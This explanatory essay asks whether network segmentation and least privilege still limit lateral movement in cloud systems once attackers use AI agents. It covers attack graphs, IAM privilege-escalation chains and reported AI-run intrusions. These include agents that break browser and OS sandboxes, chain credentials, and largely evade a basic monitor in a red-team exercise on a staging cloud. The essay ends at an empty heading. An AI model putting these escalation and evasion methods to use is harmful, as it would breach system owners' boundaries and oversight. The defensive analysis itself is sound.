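# Whether limiting lateral movement still protects cloud systems against AI-driven attackers

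## What lateral movement is and how clouds try to limit it

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first machine or account they compromise to others in the same system. It matters because the easiest machine to break into rarely holds what the intruder wants. Security engineers limit it mainly through segmentation, which divides a system into parts that can reach each other only where a rule allows it, and least privilege, which gives each person, program or machine only the permissions it needs.

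Segmentation and least privilege took shape when attackers were people, who get tired, overlook things and can't work in many places at once. Attackers now also use AI agents, which are language models that plan, use tools, read the results and continue without a person directing each step. An agent can test possible routes through a system far faster and more completely than a person can. Anyone who keeps data in a cloud, on machines, storage and databases rented from a provider such as Amazon or Google, therefore has a practical reason to ask whether the two practices still protect against such attackers.

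### From a web server to a customer database

Pellow, an invented company, sells tea by post and runs its shop in a cloud. A web server shows the product pages. An order service takes payments and addresses, and a customer database stores them. A deployment tool installs new versions of all this software. The web server is the most exposed part because it has to accept traffic from anyone on the internet. One day an intruder uses a flaw in the web server's software to run commands on it.

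The intruder has little of value so far. The server holds pictures of tea and the text of public pages, while the names, addresses and order histories are stored elsewhere. So the intruder checks which other machines respond. They also check what the server itself is allowed to do, because in a cloud a machine has an identity, as does any user or program to which the cloud grants permissions. A credential (a password, key or token) proves that identity to the system.

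The web server's identity has the permissions it needs to read the picture store and write logs. It can also read a folder of configuration files, because an engineer wanted that access during a migration two years ago and nobody removed it. One of the files contains a credential for the deployment tool, which can change the order service. The order service can read the customer database.

The intruder needed a software flaw only to get in. Pellow's own rules allowed every later step. Such a chain of steps is called an attack path. A permission graph, which maps which identities can use, change or become which others and what data they can reach, would have shown it, but nobody at Pellow had drawn one. Researchers add network routes and software flaws to such maps and call the result an attack graph. Everything the intruder can reach from the web server is the server's blast radius. Pellow's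 web server looked harmless, but its blast radius included every customer. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the term "blast area" instead.

### Network boundaries

Pellow could have blocked the path in several places. Some of these measures limit which machines can exchange traffic. The company could have kept customer data in a separate cloud account, which by default shares neither a network nor permissions with the account that runs the shop. It could have put the database on a private network with no route from the internet. Within that network, it could have written firewall rules between workloads (programs together with the machines they run on) so that the database accepts connections only from the order service.

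CISA defines network segmentation as dividing a network into distinct pieces that group related resources, to limit access to them and restrict communication between them. It distinguishes macrosegmentation, which makes a few large pieces, such as one for software under development and one for the live shop, from microsegmentation, which makes many small ones that can be as narrow as a single application or workflow. CISA's example is close to Pellow's case. A traditional network might place all of a data centre's servers in one segment, where any compromised device in the organisation can potentially reach them. After microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the servers that its business function requires.

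The smaller pieces take more work to set up. An organisation has to find out which programs depend on which others before it can safely block all other connections, and CISA recommends working in phases, one application or environment at a time. It also suggests running new rules in a permissive mode first, which flags violations but lets the traffic through, because blocking a forgotten dependency could disrupt the business. Organisations may be tempted to leave the rules in permissive mode, where they can help to notice an intruder but do not stop one.

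### Identity boundaries

Other controls limit what an identity may do, wherever its requests come from. The basic unit is the permission, such as permission to read one storage folder. Companies usually group permissions into roles, which a person or program takes on for a task. The principle of least privilege guides which permissions a role should include. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as limiting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". At Pellow, this would have meant withdrawing the web server's permission to read configuration files on the day the migration ended.

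Credentials can also expire. If the one in Pellow's file had lasted half an hour, it would have been useless long before the intruder opened the file. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) recommends that every service prove its identity to the others with a short-lived credential, and that connections between services close when the credential expires, or after as little as 15 to 30 minutes. Expiry works better against an intruder who takes a credential elsewhere than against one who still controls the web server, because the latter also receives the server's next credential. A program can also explore much more of an unfamiliar system in half an hour than a person can.

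The last kind of identity boundary is an organisation-wide limit, set above all of a company's accounts. An identity can do only what both this limit and its own permissions allow, so a rule against exporting customer records holds even if an engineer mistakenly grants that permission within an account.

In a cloud, identity boundaries often matter more than network boundaries because nearly everything, from starting a machine to copying stored data, happens through a request to the provider's interface. The provider carries out the request if the credential is genuine and the identity has the permission. In an office network, reaching a database meant sending traffic to it, and a firewall on the way could block that traffic. A request to copy the backup of Pellow's database goes to the provider instead, so even a correct firewall rule between the web server and the database can't block it.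 Providers let customers close part of this gap by tying a permission to a network location, but the location is then checked as a condition on the permission.

Chandramouli and Butcher add that rules based on network addresses need upkeep, because cloud applications constantly move between machines for availability and performance. In their scheme, a network rule permits one range of addresses to contact another. An identity rule permits one named application to contact another, and can limit the first to reading from the public part of the second. The identity rule is narrower and stays correct when either application moves.

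They nevertheless reject a design that relies on identity alone. A company with systems in its own buildings and in several clouds still needs network location to judge the risk of a request, service identities are hard to keep consistent across such a mixture, and some regulations require network controls. They recommend keeping the network rules fairly loose and static and basing the detailed, changeable rules on identity, which they expect to give better security than either kind of rule alone. This seems right for Pellow too. The firewall rule would have stopped an intruder who tried to reach the database directly from the web server, and withdrawing the permission would have stopped the one who went around the firewall.

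### Zero trust

The philosophy behind these measures is called zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard US government account, defines it as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Older designs put a strong perimeter around the company's network and gave anyone logged in inside it access to a broad range of resources, so an intruder who got through could move laterally unhindered.

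Rose and colleagues compare the older design to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then enter a boarding area in which everyone is trusted. They call this area an implicit trust zone and advise making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. In the airport, that would mean a check at each gate and another at the aircraft door.

To check a request, an enforcement point holds it and passes it to a decision point, which compares the user's identity, the state of the device and other evidence (the time, location and past behaviour) with the company's policy. The enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. Permission to use one resource does not extend to others. In CISA's example, a user on a known device during office hours may get different access from the same user on an unknown device at night in a foreign country.

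Rose and colleagues trace the idea of zero trust to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core", which shifted attention from the perimeter to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the weakness of relying on a single static defence around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. According to Swartz (2025), in *What to Expect When Starting Out With Microsegmentation*, Kindervag's second report on the subject already tied it to segmentation. Swartz, who works for Illumio, a company that sells segmentation, holds that zero trust is impossible without microsegmentation. This goes further than NIST, since Rose and colleagues treat microsegmentation as one of several approaches.

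A May 2021 executive order instructed US federal agencies to adopt zero trust. In January 2022 the White House budget office told them to isolate their environments so that an adversary who compromises one application "cannot easily move laterally" into others. CISA's July 2025 guide to microsegmentation is part of the same effort. NIST's practice guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, produced with 24 collaborators, describes example systems that span an organisation's own premises and several clouds.

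The word "easily" matters in that instruction because how difficult something is depends on who is trying to do it. Zero trust also has a limit that more checking can't remove. As SecurityWeek says of disloyal employees, someone with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow. An intruder with a stolen credential is in much the same position, though a second proof of identity or a check on the device may catch them. In 2020, Rose and colleagues listed how attackers would adapt to zero trust among the gaps in knowledge that needed research.

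### What an AI agent adds

Speed is the most visible thing AI adds to an attack. *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, by the security company Elastic, reconstructs an AI-run intrusion into Amazon's cloud in which 56 requests reached the provider's interface within 141 milliseconds. No language model can choose requests one by one that fast, so a script almost certainly sent them as a batch, and attackers had scripts long before they had AI agents. Between batches, the agent reads the responses, works out which permissions are useful, and chooses what to try next, which used to take a skilled person's attention.

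The same intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four accounts, which points to patience as a less dramatic advantage. Pellow's forgotten permission was one dull line among perhaps thousands, and a human intruder might well have given up before reaching it or gone for something more promising. An agent can read the whole list, and several agents can split it up and work in parallel.

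AI agents can also reduce the time and labor an attack takes. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports an investigation by the security firm Sygnia in which a lone attacker used agentic AI to complete in 72 hours a cloud attack that would otherwise have taken weeks. The "weeks" figure is an estimate, since nobody ran the slower version for comparison. According to CyberInsider, Google's analysts describe a similar case in which one criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. If one person can do in days what took a group weeks, companies that were once too small to justify the effort become worthwhile targets.

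Reports of "AI attacks" cover very different degrees of automation. In an AI-assisted attack, a person runs the intrusion and uses a model for parts of it, such as writing code or a deceptive email. In an end-to-end attack, an agent carries out the intrusion from entry to goal, and people only build the system and start it. Much of what investigators have found falls between the two. MSSP Alert's article *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* summarises a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese-backed group used the company's AI model Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt.

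A year later, some attacks run without human operators. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports on an attack that Google's threat analysts made public on 16 November 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that one framework in Google's findings attacked software flaws without human input, though fixes for those flaws already existed. Whether the attack was the first fully automated one depends on what one counts, since TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece from August, had already described an intrusion into a large AI platform as the work of an agent from start to finish. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) cites an evaluation involving the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that agents can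 chain credentials and tools to reach beyond their direct permissions.

The degree of automation matters to a defender chiefly because waiting for human approval slows an attack. The person who has to approve the next step may be asleep, which gives the defender time. An end-to-end automated attack has no such pauses, but it may be easier to notice. Otto reports that the automated tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces.

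### Two questions for defenders

This raises the question of whether segmentation and least privilege keep their value against such an attacker. No attacker, however fast, can use a permission that does not exist, so if Pellow had withdrawn the old one, an agent would have been refused just as a person would. But large companies have many old permissions, and some of their protection may always have come from nobody having the time to look through them all.

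The other question is whether defenders should put their next hour of work into hardening or into detection and response. Hardening means removing or narrowing routes and permissions before any attack, as segmentation and least privilege do. Detection and response means noticing an intruder and cutting off their access during the attack, if possible within the breakout time, the interval between first access and first lateral movement. The two overlap. CISA lists better visibility as a benefit of microsegmentation, and advises anyone choosing a method to learn how an adversary could bypass it, so that they can at least monitor the bypass if they cannot block it. A boundary that fails to stop an agent may still slow it down or force it to make requests that set off an alarm.

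## The view that limiting movement keeps its value

The case for segmentation and least privilege against AI agents is that searching a system can reveal only routes that already exist. Withdrawing Pellow's forgotten permission would therefore have stopped an agent as surely as a person.

Suppose an intruder has compromised a machine from which 40 routes look plausible but only one works. A person with time to try five at random finds the working route 12.5 per cent of the time, while a program that tries all 40 always finds it. If the company removes that route, both fail every time.

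Before the removal, the route was open, and the company was protected from the person because the person would probably miss it. That is no protection against a program that tries every route, so the removal is worth more than before. It lowers the person's chance of success by 12.5 percentage points and the program's by 100. On this reasoning, AI agents make hardening more worthwhile, provided that it closes every working route, since a company that leaves a few open does much worse against the program than against the person.

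The example also assumes that the company knows which route works. To find out, the company has to search as thoroughly as the program does. Researchers have studied how to do that since the 1990s.

### How an attack graph works

Each node in an attack graph represents something an intruder might control or reach, such as a machine, an identity or a data store. Each edge represents a step the intruder could take from one node to another. A step has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can take it, and effects. To take over the deployment tool at Pellow, the intruder must hold the tool's credential and be able to send it requests. The effect is control of the tool, which is in turn a precondition for changing the order service. The target is reachable if a chain of steps leads to it from what the intruder already has.

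A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no such chain, and the minimum cut is the smallest such set. Pellow's graph is a single chain, so removing any one edge would break it. But the company cannot stop the order service from reading the customer database, or the deployment tool from updating the order service, without closing the shop. It can do without the web server's forgotten permission. If a second forgotten permission let the web server copy the database's backups, the minimum cut would be two edges. If instead twenty other machines could read the configuration folder, one edge would still be enough, because Pellow could cut them all off by deleting the credential from the folder.

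Removing connections separates the target only from particular starting points. An intruder who begins on the order service is one permitted connection away from the database, and Pellow needs that connection. The argument for removing others is therefore that fewer starting points will lead to the target, though removal can't guarantee that none will.

Researchers do not agree on what an attack graph is. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and trees that found over 90 definitions. A node is a single fact about the system in some definitions and a description of the entire system at one moment in others. This choice determined how large a network researchers could analyse.

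### From whiteboards to BloodHound

Red teams, people an organisation asks to test it by attacking it, used to draw attack graphs by hand. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing describe diagrams that filled floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, and consider the method impractical beyond a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues (2002) automated the work with a model checker, a program that examines every state a modelled system can reach and looks for one that breaks a given rule (paper reproduced in Longstaff and Wing, 2004, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*). Their rule was that no intruder gains full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm. Model checkers typically return one violation, but Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to return all of them, which together make up the attack graph.

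Their first test network had two machines behind a firewall, and the analysis took about five seconds. They then added two more machines, four more kinds of attack step and several new flaws. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Each node described the state of the whole network, so the same steps taken in a different order passed through different nodes. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the tool on ten machines with five flaws each and got a graph of ten million edges.

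Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) had by then avoided the problem with *MulVAL*, a tool that stores separate facts, such as that a program has a certain flaw or that the intruder controls a certain machine. It applies rules to derive new facts until nothing new follows. The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that an intruder who gains a new foothold keeps the earlier ones. The order of the steps therefore doesn't matter, and a fact stays true once derived. The number of facts grows as a fixed power of the network's size, whereas the number of whole-network states can double with every added detail. On an ordinary PC of the time, the analysis took under 4 seconds for 1,000 machines and about 16 seconds for 2,000.

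MulVAL also analyzed part of a real network with 700 users and found four software flaws on the workstations. One let an outsider reach the users' files, and the administrators patched it. The other three worked only for someone already logged in. Since only trusted users could log in, outsiders could not exploit these flaws once the first was patched, so the administrators could leave them alone and avoid a restart.

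A simulated attack on the same layout supports this view even better, because the remedy involved no patching. Flaws in a web server and a file server let an intruder advance from the internet to the users' private files. The researchers moved the public web pages off the file server and blocked traffic from the network's outer zone, which held the web server, to its inner zone. When they ran the analysis again, it found no breach of the security policy. Both flaws remained, but segmentation had made the one in the file server unreachable.

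In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon applied attack graphs to logins. In what they call an identity snowball attack, an intruder on one machine uses the privileges of the users logged in there to get into other machines, then does the same with the users logged in to those. They evaluated their system, Heat-ray, on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It let administrators cut by 96 per cent the number of machines from which someone could launch a large snowball attack.

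That work inspired BloodHound, according to Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*. BloodHound maps Active Directory, Microsoft's default system for managing accounts and access in Windows networks. It computes the shortest path from a compromised account to the domain administrator, the account with the highest privileges. Attackers had previously relied on experience, rules of thumb and luck to get there. BloodHound removed much of the protection that obscurity had given Windows networks, so something like the 40-route example had already happened there before AI agents arrived. Attackers and administrators both adopted the tool, and administrators then had to decide which edges to remove.

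### Which edges to remove

A computer can quickly tell whether a target is reachable, even on a large graph. Checking a proposed defence is just as quick. Jha and colleagues delete every edge it would remove and test whether the target is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The minimum cut is also fast to compute if the defender can remove each edge separately. Some edges may have to stay, like the order service's access to Pellow's database, but the program can give those infinite weight.

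The problem becomes hard when one measure removes many edges. A patch removes every step that depends on the flaw it fixes, and different routes may share flaws. Suppose one route needs flaws A and B, another needs B and C, and a third needs A and C. No single patch closes all three routes, but any two do. With hundreds of flaws, there are too many combinations to try them all. Jha and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of measures that closes every route is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case.

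They offer a greedy method instead. It picks the attack step that occurs in the most successful combinations, deletes its edges and repeats until no route is left. The result may be larger than necessary, but by no more than a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d, where d is the number of combinations that contain the most common step. If d is 100, the factor is about 5.2, which could mean a lot of extra work.

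A limited budget also makes defence difficult. Guo and colleagues consider an administrator who can block only a limited number of edges, such as eight in a working day if each takes an hour to audit and block. In their model, each step can fail, and the attacker's chance of completing a path is the product of the success rates of its steps. The attacker picks the path with the highest chance of success. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a standard shortest-path algorithm finds that path easily. The administrator has to choose the edges whose removal most reduces the attacker's best chance, which is NP-hard even when all attack paths are short.

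Guo and colleagues make the problem manageable by using the shape of Active Directory graphs. Permissions tend to follow the organisation chart, with separate branches for departments such as human resources and marketing, so the graph looks like a tree with some extra edges for exceptions. Their algorithms handle graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, but these were synthetic because organisations treat the real ones as sensitive. Permissions in a cloud may also not be as tidy. Pellow's attack path began with a permission that didn't follow the usual structure.

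Finding the best cut is hard, while finding a path is easy, but in practice a defender only needs a cut that works and that the company can afford. The company can check with little computation whether a cut works.

The theory also does not depend on attackers overlooking anything. Sheyner and colleagues included every attack that their model allowed, and Guo and colleagues let the attacker observe the defence before choosing a path. AI agents make real attackers more like the attacker in these models. A cut that was sound under those assumptions remains sound when attackers search faster.

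### Friction and blocking

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) states the implications for defenders most clearly. Anthropic published the guide in April, the same week it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The guide distinguishes hard barriers from measures that only make an attack tedious, such as extra hops between machines, rate limits on requests, services on unusual network ports, and login codes sent by text message. Anthropic expects the tedious measures to be much less effective against an attacker that can grind through them. The guide recommends controls that hold against unlimited patience, such as credentials bound to a piece of hardware, access tokens that expire, and "network paths that do not exist".

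Guo and colleagues' product formula makes it easy to calculate the difference between adding friction to a step and blocking it. If the three steps of a path succeed 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time, an intruder completes the path 36 per cent of the time. Friction that reduces the last step's success rate to 5 per cent lowers the total to 3.6 per cent, which would stop almost anyone who tried once. But a program that makes 100 independent attempts would get through at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Blocking the last step reduces the total to zero, however many attempts the program makes.

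The 97 per cent figure holds only if nobody notices the first 99 attempts. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) models attacks in which each step may also be detected, and detection ends the attack. If each attempt is as likely to get the intruder caught as to succeed, an intruder who keeps trying succeeds only half the time. Making movement harder therefore keeps some of its value where someone is watching and able to act.

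Research on edge blocking sometimes fails to distinguish between removing access and monitoring it. The thesis *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) counts both revoking access and adding surveillance as ways to block an edge. Guo and colleagues do the same and give every blocked edge a failure rate of 100 per cent. That is reasonable for revoked access, but a monitored edge is still open, and an intruder may cross it before anyone responds.

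Some controls are hard to classify as friction or barriers. A token becomes a hard barrier only once it expires. Segmentation can be either. Anthropic says segmentation can still reduce blast radius but calls it "a backstop" and puts more weight on identity rules, which would, for instance, stop a compromised build server from querying the live databases.

This ranking seems right for coarse segments, where an intruder needs only an extra hop through a machine allowed to communicate with both sides. But it gives too little weight to a rule that leaves no route at all, which is a hard barrier by Anthropic's own criterion. On this reading, the guide supports the view that limiting movement keeps its value, while favouring least privilege over segmentation.

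Anthropic says it ranked its advice by which controls it had seen hold and which it had seen degrade. The UK government's AI Security Institute came to a compatible conclusion. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that the institute thought its results on Mythos Preview showed the importance of strong access controls, patching, secure configuration and logging. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who have worked with the models, but they deserve less than trials that test agents directly against the boundaries.

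### Edges missing from the graph

The argument is weakest where the graph differs from the system. Jha and colleagues call their graphs exhaustive "with respect to a model". They prove that every attack possible in the model appears in the graph, but the proof doesn't cover routes that the model leaves out.

Unknown software flaws are the most obvious omission. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could use it only to crash machines, which helps little in moving between them. But the model also found a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave it full control of a machine. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and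 combine those blocks into a complete one.

Boundaries are also software. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Mythos Preview as the first model to break consistently through the sandboxes of modern browsers and operating systems, the barriers that confine a program. Withdrawing a permission likewise stops an intruder only as long as the program that checks permissions works correctly.

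Ou and colleagues partly answered this in 2005. Their tool, MulVAL, can add an imaginary flaw to each program in turn and test whether an intruder could then reach anything forbidden. Computing time is not a major obstacle. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing one flaw at a time took 12 seconds, and testing all 190 pairs took 273 seconds. At the same rate per combination, testing all 1,140 groups of three would have taken about 27 minutes.

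If a network passes the test with two flaws, an intruder needs new flaws in at least three different programs. That guarantee is more modest than "no path exists", but more useful. As AI makes flaws easier to find, the owner has to test with more of them, and fewer networks will pass. Existing boundaries still help because each one may force the intruder to find another flaw. Anthropic's description of extra hops as friction fits hops that use an existing permission, which are merely tedious, but a hop that requires a new flaw may stop an intruder who has none left.

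A leaked credential can add an edge to an attack graph without any software flaw. On the real network that MulVAL analysed, the three unpatched flaws were harmless only while logins were limited to trusted users. An outsider with one stolen password could have begun to exploit them. Anthropic warns that permanent keys, credentials embedded in code and shared passwords are among the first things an attacker will find with a model's help. A stolen credential is not enough on its own if access also depends on a particular piece of hardware. This requirement blocks many of the edges missing from a company's graph at once, even if the company doesn't know where copies of its credentials are.

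The remaining gap is cloud services that the graph doesn't model. In *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, Kohler (2026) announces an extension of BloodHound to Amazon's cloud. Kohler is chief product officer at SpecterOps, which sells the tool. In one of Kohler's examples, an identity in a development account can change a program that has greater privileges than the identity does. The changed program gives it a path to the live system through a role in another account. No single policy grants the development account access to the live system, so only someone who reads the policies together can see the path.

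The extension models more than 150 kinds of relationship across ten services, far fewer than Amazon offers. Kohler says the company chose the services where its consultants most often see lateral movement. Starting with the usual routes makes sense against attackers who follow habit, but an agent that tries everything has less reason to keep to them. A company can narrow this gap without modelling more services. Pellow, for example, could set an organisation-wide limit that forbids every cloud service it does not use. A permission mistakenly granted in one of those services would then be unusable, even if no graph included it.

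## The view that exhaustive search wears hardening down

The 40-route example favours hardening because the company had only one working route and closed it. A large company, with hundreds of cloud accounts and thousands of identities, probably has several working routes to anything valuable. It will overlook some of them, and an attacker who tries every route needs only one. People who hold this view accept that a closed route stops every attacker, but they doubt that a large company ever closes them all, and they think AI agents remove most of the benefit of closing some.

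Suppose that two of the 40 routes work and the company closes one. The closed route still looks plausible from outside, so an intruder still has 40 to try. Before the repair, a person who tries five at random has a 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76 per cent, chance of missing both working routes, and so about a 24 per cent chance of getting in. After the repair, the chance of getting in is 12.5 per cent, so the repair roughly halves the danger from a person. A program that tries all 40 routes gets in every time, before and after the repair.

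Each repair therefore gives some protection against the person, but the repairs don't protect against the program until every route is closed. Even a careful company may not get that far. If it has 20 working routes and its reviewers have an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one, they will catch all 20 only about 36 per cent of the time.

### Permissions that combine

The forgotten permission on Pellow's web server was a mistake, and anyone who checked whether the server still needed it would have removed it. But some attack paths consist entirely of permissions that people need.

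Suppose a support worker at Pellow is allowed to reset colleagues' passwords, because people forget them, and the finance manager is allowed to export customer records for the accountants. Pellow has deliberately denied the support worker access to those records. But the support worker, or an intruder with the support worker's credential, can reset the manager's password, log in as the manager and export all the records. This is a problem of composition, in which permissions that are each justified can together grant access nobody intended.

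Companies usually apply least privilege by checking whether the holder of each permission needs it. That works well against excess permissions, which *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measures in serverless functions, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. An intruder who takes over a function with more permissions than it needs may be able to read unrelated storage, move to other services, obtain broader permissions or create new resources to keep their access. Removing the excess permissions limits how much an intruder can reach. At Pellow, though, the support worker and the manager both need the permissions they have, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time finds none to remove.

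The reviewer would have to ask instead what rights an identity could eventually obtain. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied that question. It represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands change the table, as when a file's owner gives someone else the right to read it. In this model, a system is safe if no sequence of commands can give a certain right to someone who should not have it.

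Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in "Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether someone could eventually gain a given access right. Commands can create new users and files as well as change rights, so the table recording who can access what may keep growing, and a search through its possible states may never end. But a search of a fixed attack graph always finishes.

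The proof rules out a checker that works on every system, but it does not make any particular cloud uncheckable. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that someone may still prove a given system safe, and they found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they called those "not terribly realistic". Practical tools therefore simplify, and an intruder can use whatever a tool leaves out. The intruder's search is similarly limited, because even an "exhaustive" agent can try only the steps it knows of, in chains up to some length.

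### Why reviews miss the combinations

Reading a cloud's policies is a poor way to find out who can do what. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes how Amazon's cloud, AWS, decides whether to grant a request. It checks policies attached to the identity and to the resource, caps on what the identity may ever do, organisation-wide limits and sometimes restrictions on the login session. An explicit refusal in any of these overrides permission in the others, and requests between accounts follow different rules from requests within one.

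In one case, somebody had apparently copied a policy from one account to another without changing the account identifiers. The policy was supposed to forbid a role from taking certain actions, but it still referred to the role in the old account. It therefore blocked nothing in the new account, although it would have looked sensible to a reviewer.

Shevrin and Margalit built a model checker that looks for sequences of steps leading to a chosen target. It can't rely on MulVAL's assumption that intruders keep whatever they gain, because in AWS one policy can grant some permissions and refuse others. An intruder may therefore have to give up a permission to gain more later.

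The security team of a large financial institution tried the tool on about 100 accounts, using data from before the policies went live. The team ran 141 queries to find who could reach particular targets, and 99 of them returned at least one path. About 60 per cent of the paths had only one step, and some of those belonged to identities that were supposed to have access. Only two paths had as many as five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that roughly half of the findings needed fixing. An exhaustive attacker could have found a great many paths at this institution, but most were short enough for a person to understand at once.

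Existing tools fail on the long chains. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, examined more than 14,000 AWS operations and identified those that can pass permissions from one identity to another. They sorted these into 219 templates of five kinds: requesting a permission, having another party grant it, inheriting it, running code under another identity, and taking over another identity's credentials. Pellow's support worker would be in the last category.

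They then compared a detector built on these templates with three publicly available ones. On 500 synthetic configurations, the older detectors missed between 12 and 26 per cent of the paths to forbidden permissions. On two real company configurations, they found none of the paths, which had five or more steps. The new detector found every path in both sets. It took less than 40 seconds on the larger company's configuration, which had 251 identities and other entities and almost 28,000 connections.

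Two companies are a small sample, and the researchers generated the test cases from known techniques, so a perfect score doesn't rule out other paths. The detector is also built on the assumption that permissions only accumulate, so it would presumably miss a path that requires the intruder to give one up. The failure of the older tools is more telling. One of them checks for 21 known patterns, and a company that got a clean result from it would have had little reason to keep looking.

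Even a correct review goes out of date. According to SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), a large organisation may have hundreds or thousands of AWS accounts, with thousands of changes a day. SpecterOps sells BloodHound, so it has an incentive to stress how hard manual review is, but one of its examples doesn't depend on these figures. A rule that trusts another account can in practice trust every identity in that account, including identities created after the rule. A new attack path can therefore appear without any change to the policy that permits it.

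*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) examines how the permissions of machine accounts changed over time in one large organisation's part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Some accounts kept returning to the same sets of permissions. Parisel reports that following these cycles reveals lasting patterns of escalation "invisible to point-in-time analysis". A quarterly review is a point-in-time analysis because it records only what each account could do on the day of the review.

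### A five-step path for less than £150

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is probably the most useful test of this view so far because AISI attacked its own cloud. Over two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to attack the institute's research platform, which runs on AWS. The teams worked on a staging copy, a separate installation for trying out changes, which held no real data but had the same defences and detection systems as the live platform. The weaknesses they found applied equally to the live platform.

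The teams assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access, who can run commands on one developer's virtual machine. The attacker aimed to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. This attacker starts from a better position than Pellow's intruder, who began on a public web server, though a researcher's stolen login might well provide the same access.

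They tried three methods. The easiest to set up was having a commercial coding agent review the platform's private source code. They also ran a model as an autonomous agent inside the staging copy and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. Finally, a security researcher directed a model interactively, approving each action before it ran and following the best leads by hand while the model kept listing others.

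The code review produced the most reports that the models rated "high" or "critical", but these reports were also the least reliable. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than rated, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs by AISI, and others were harmless because of a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so the method that had seemed least demanding took the most human time. An attacker inside the system can sort leads with less effort by trying them, although every attempt risks setting off an alarm.

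The autonomous agent and the human-directed model both found a misconfiguration in the platform's isolation. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to gain higher privileges, move laterally and reach other users' running work and data, without the victims having to click on anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

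Those prices leave out wages, and building the automated test took engineering time. But an attacker has to build such an agent only once and can then use it on one company after another. The chain also began with a mistake, so it isn't a pure case of composition like the one at Pellow. It still supports the view, because the mistake gave access to other people's data only as part of a five-step sequence of the kind AISI's cyber ranges test. Someone who looked at the steps separately would probably have overlooked them.

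Two monitoring systems were running during the exercise. The basic one, a commercial alerting product, flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced one scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine. It correctly marked some of the more aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging copy. AISI does not report whether these alerts covered the five-step chain itself, or whether they came early enough for someone to stop it. An agent that tries many routes makes many failed attempts, and a good monitor can evidently detect some of them. A company with only the basic product would have had no warning before the data was taken, and might not have discovered the theft even afterwards.

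### Skyhawk's claim

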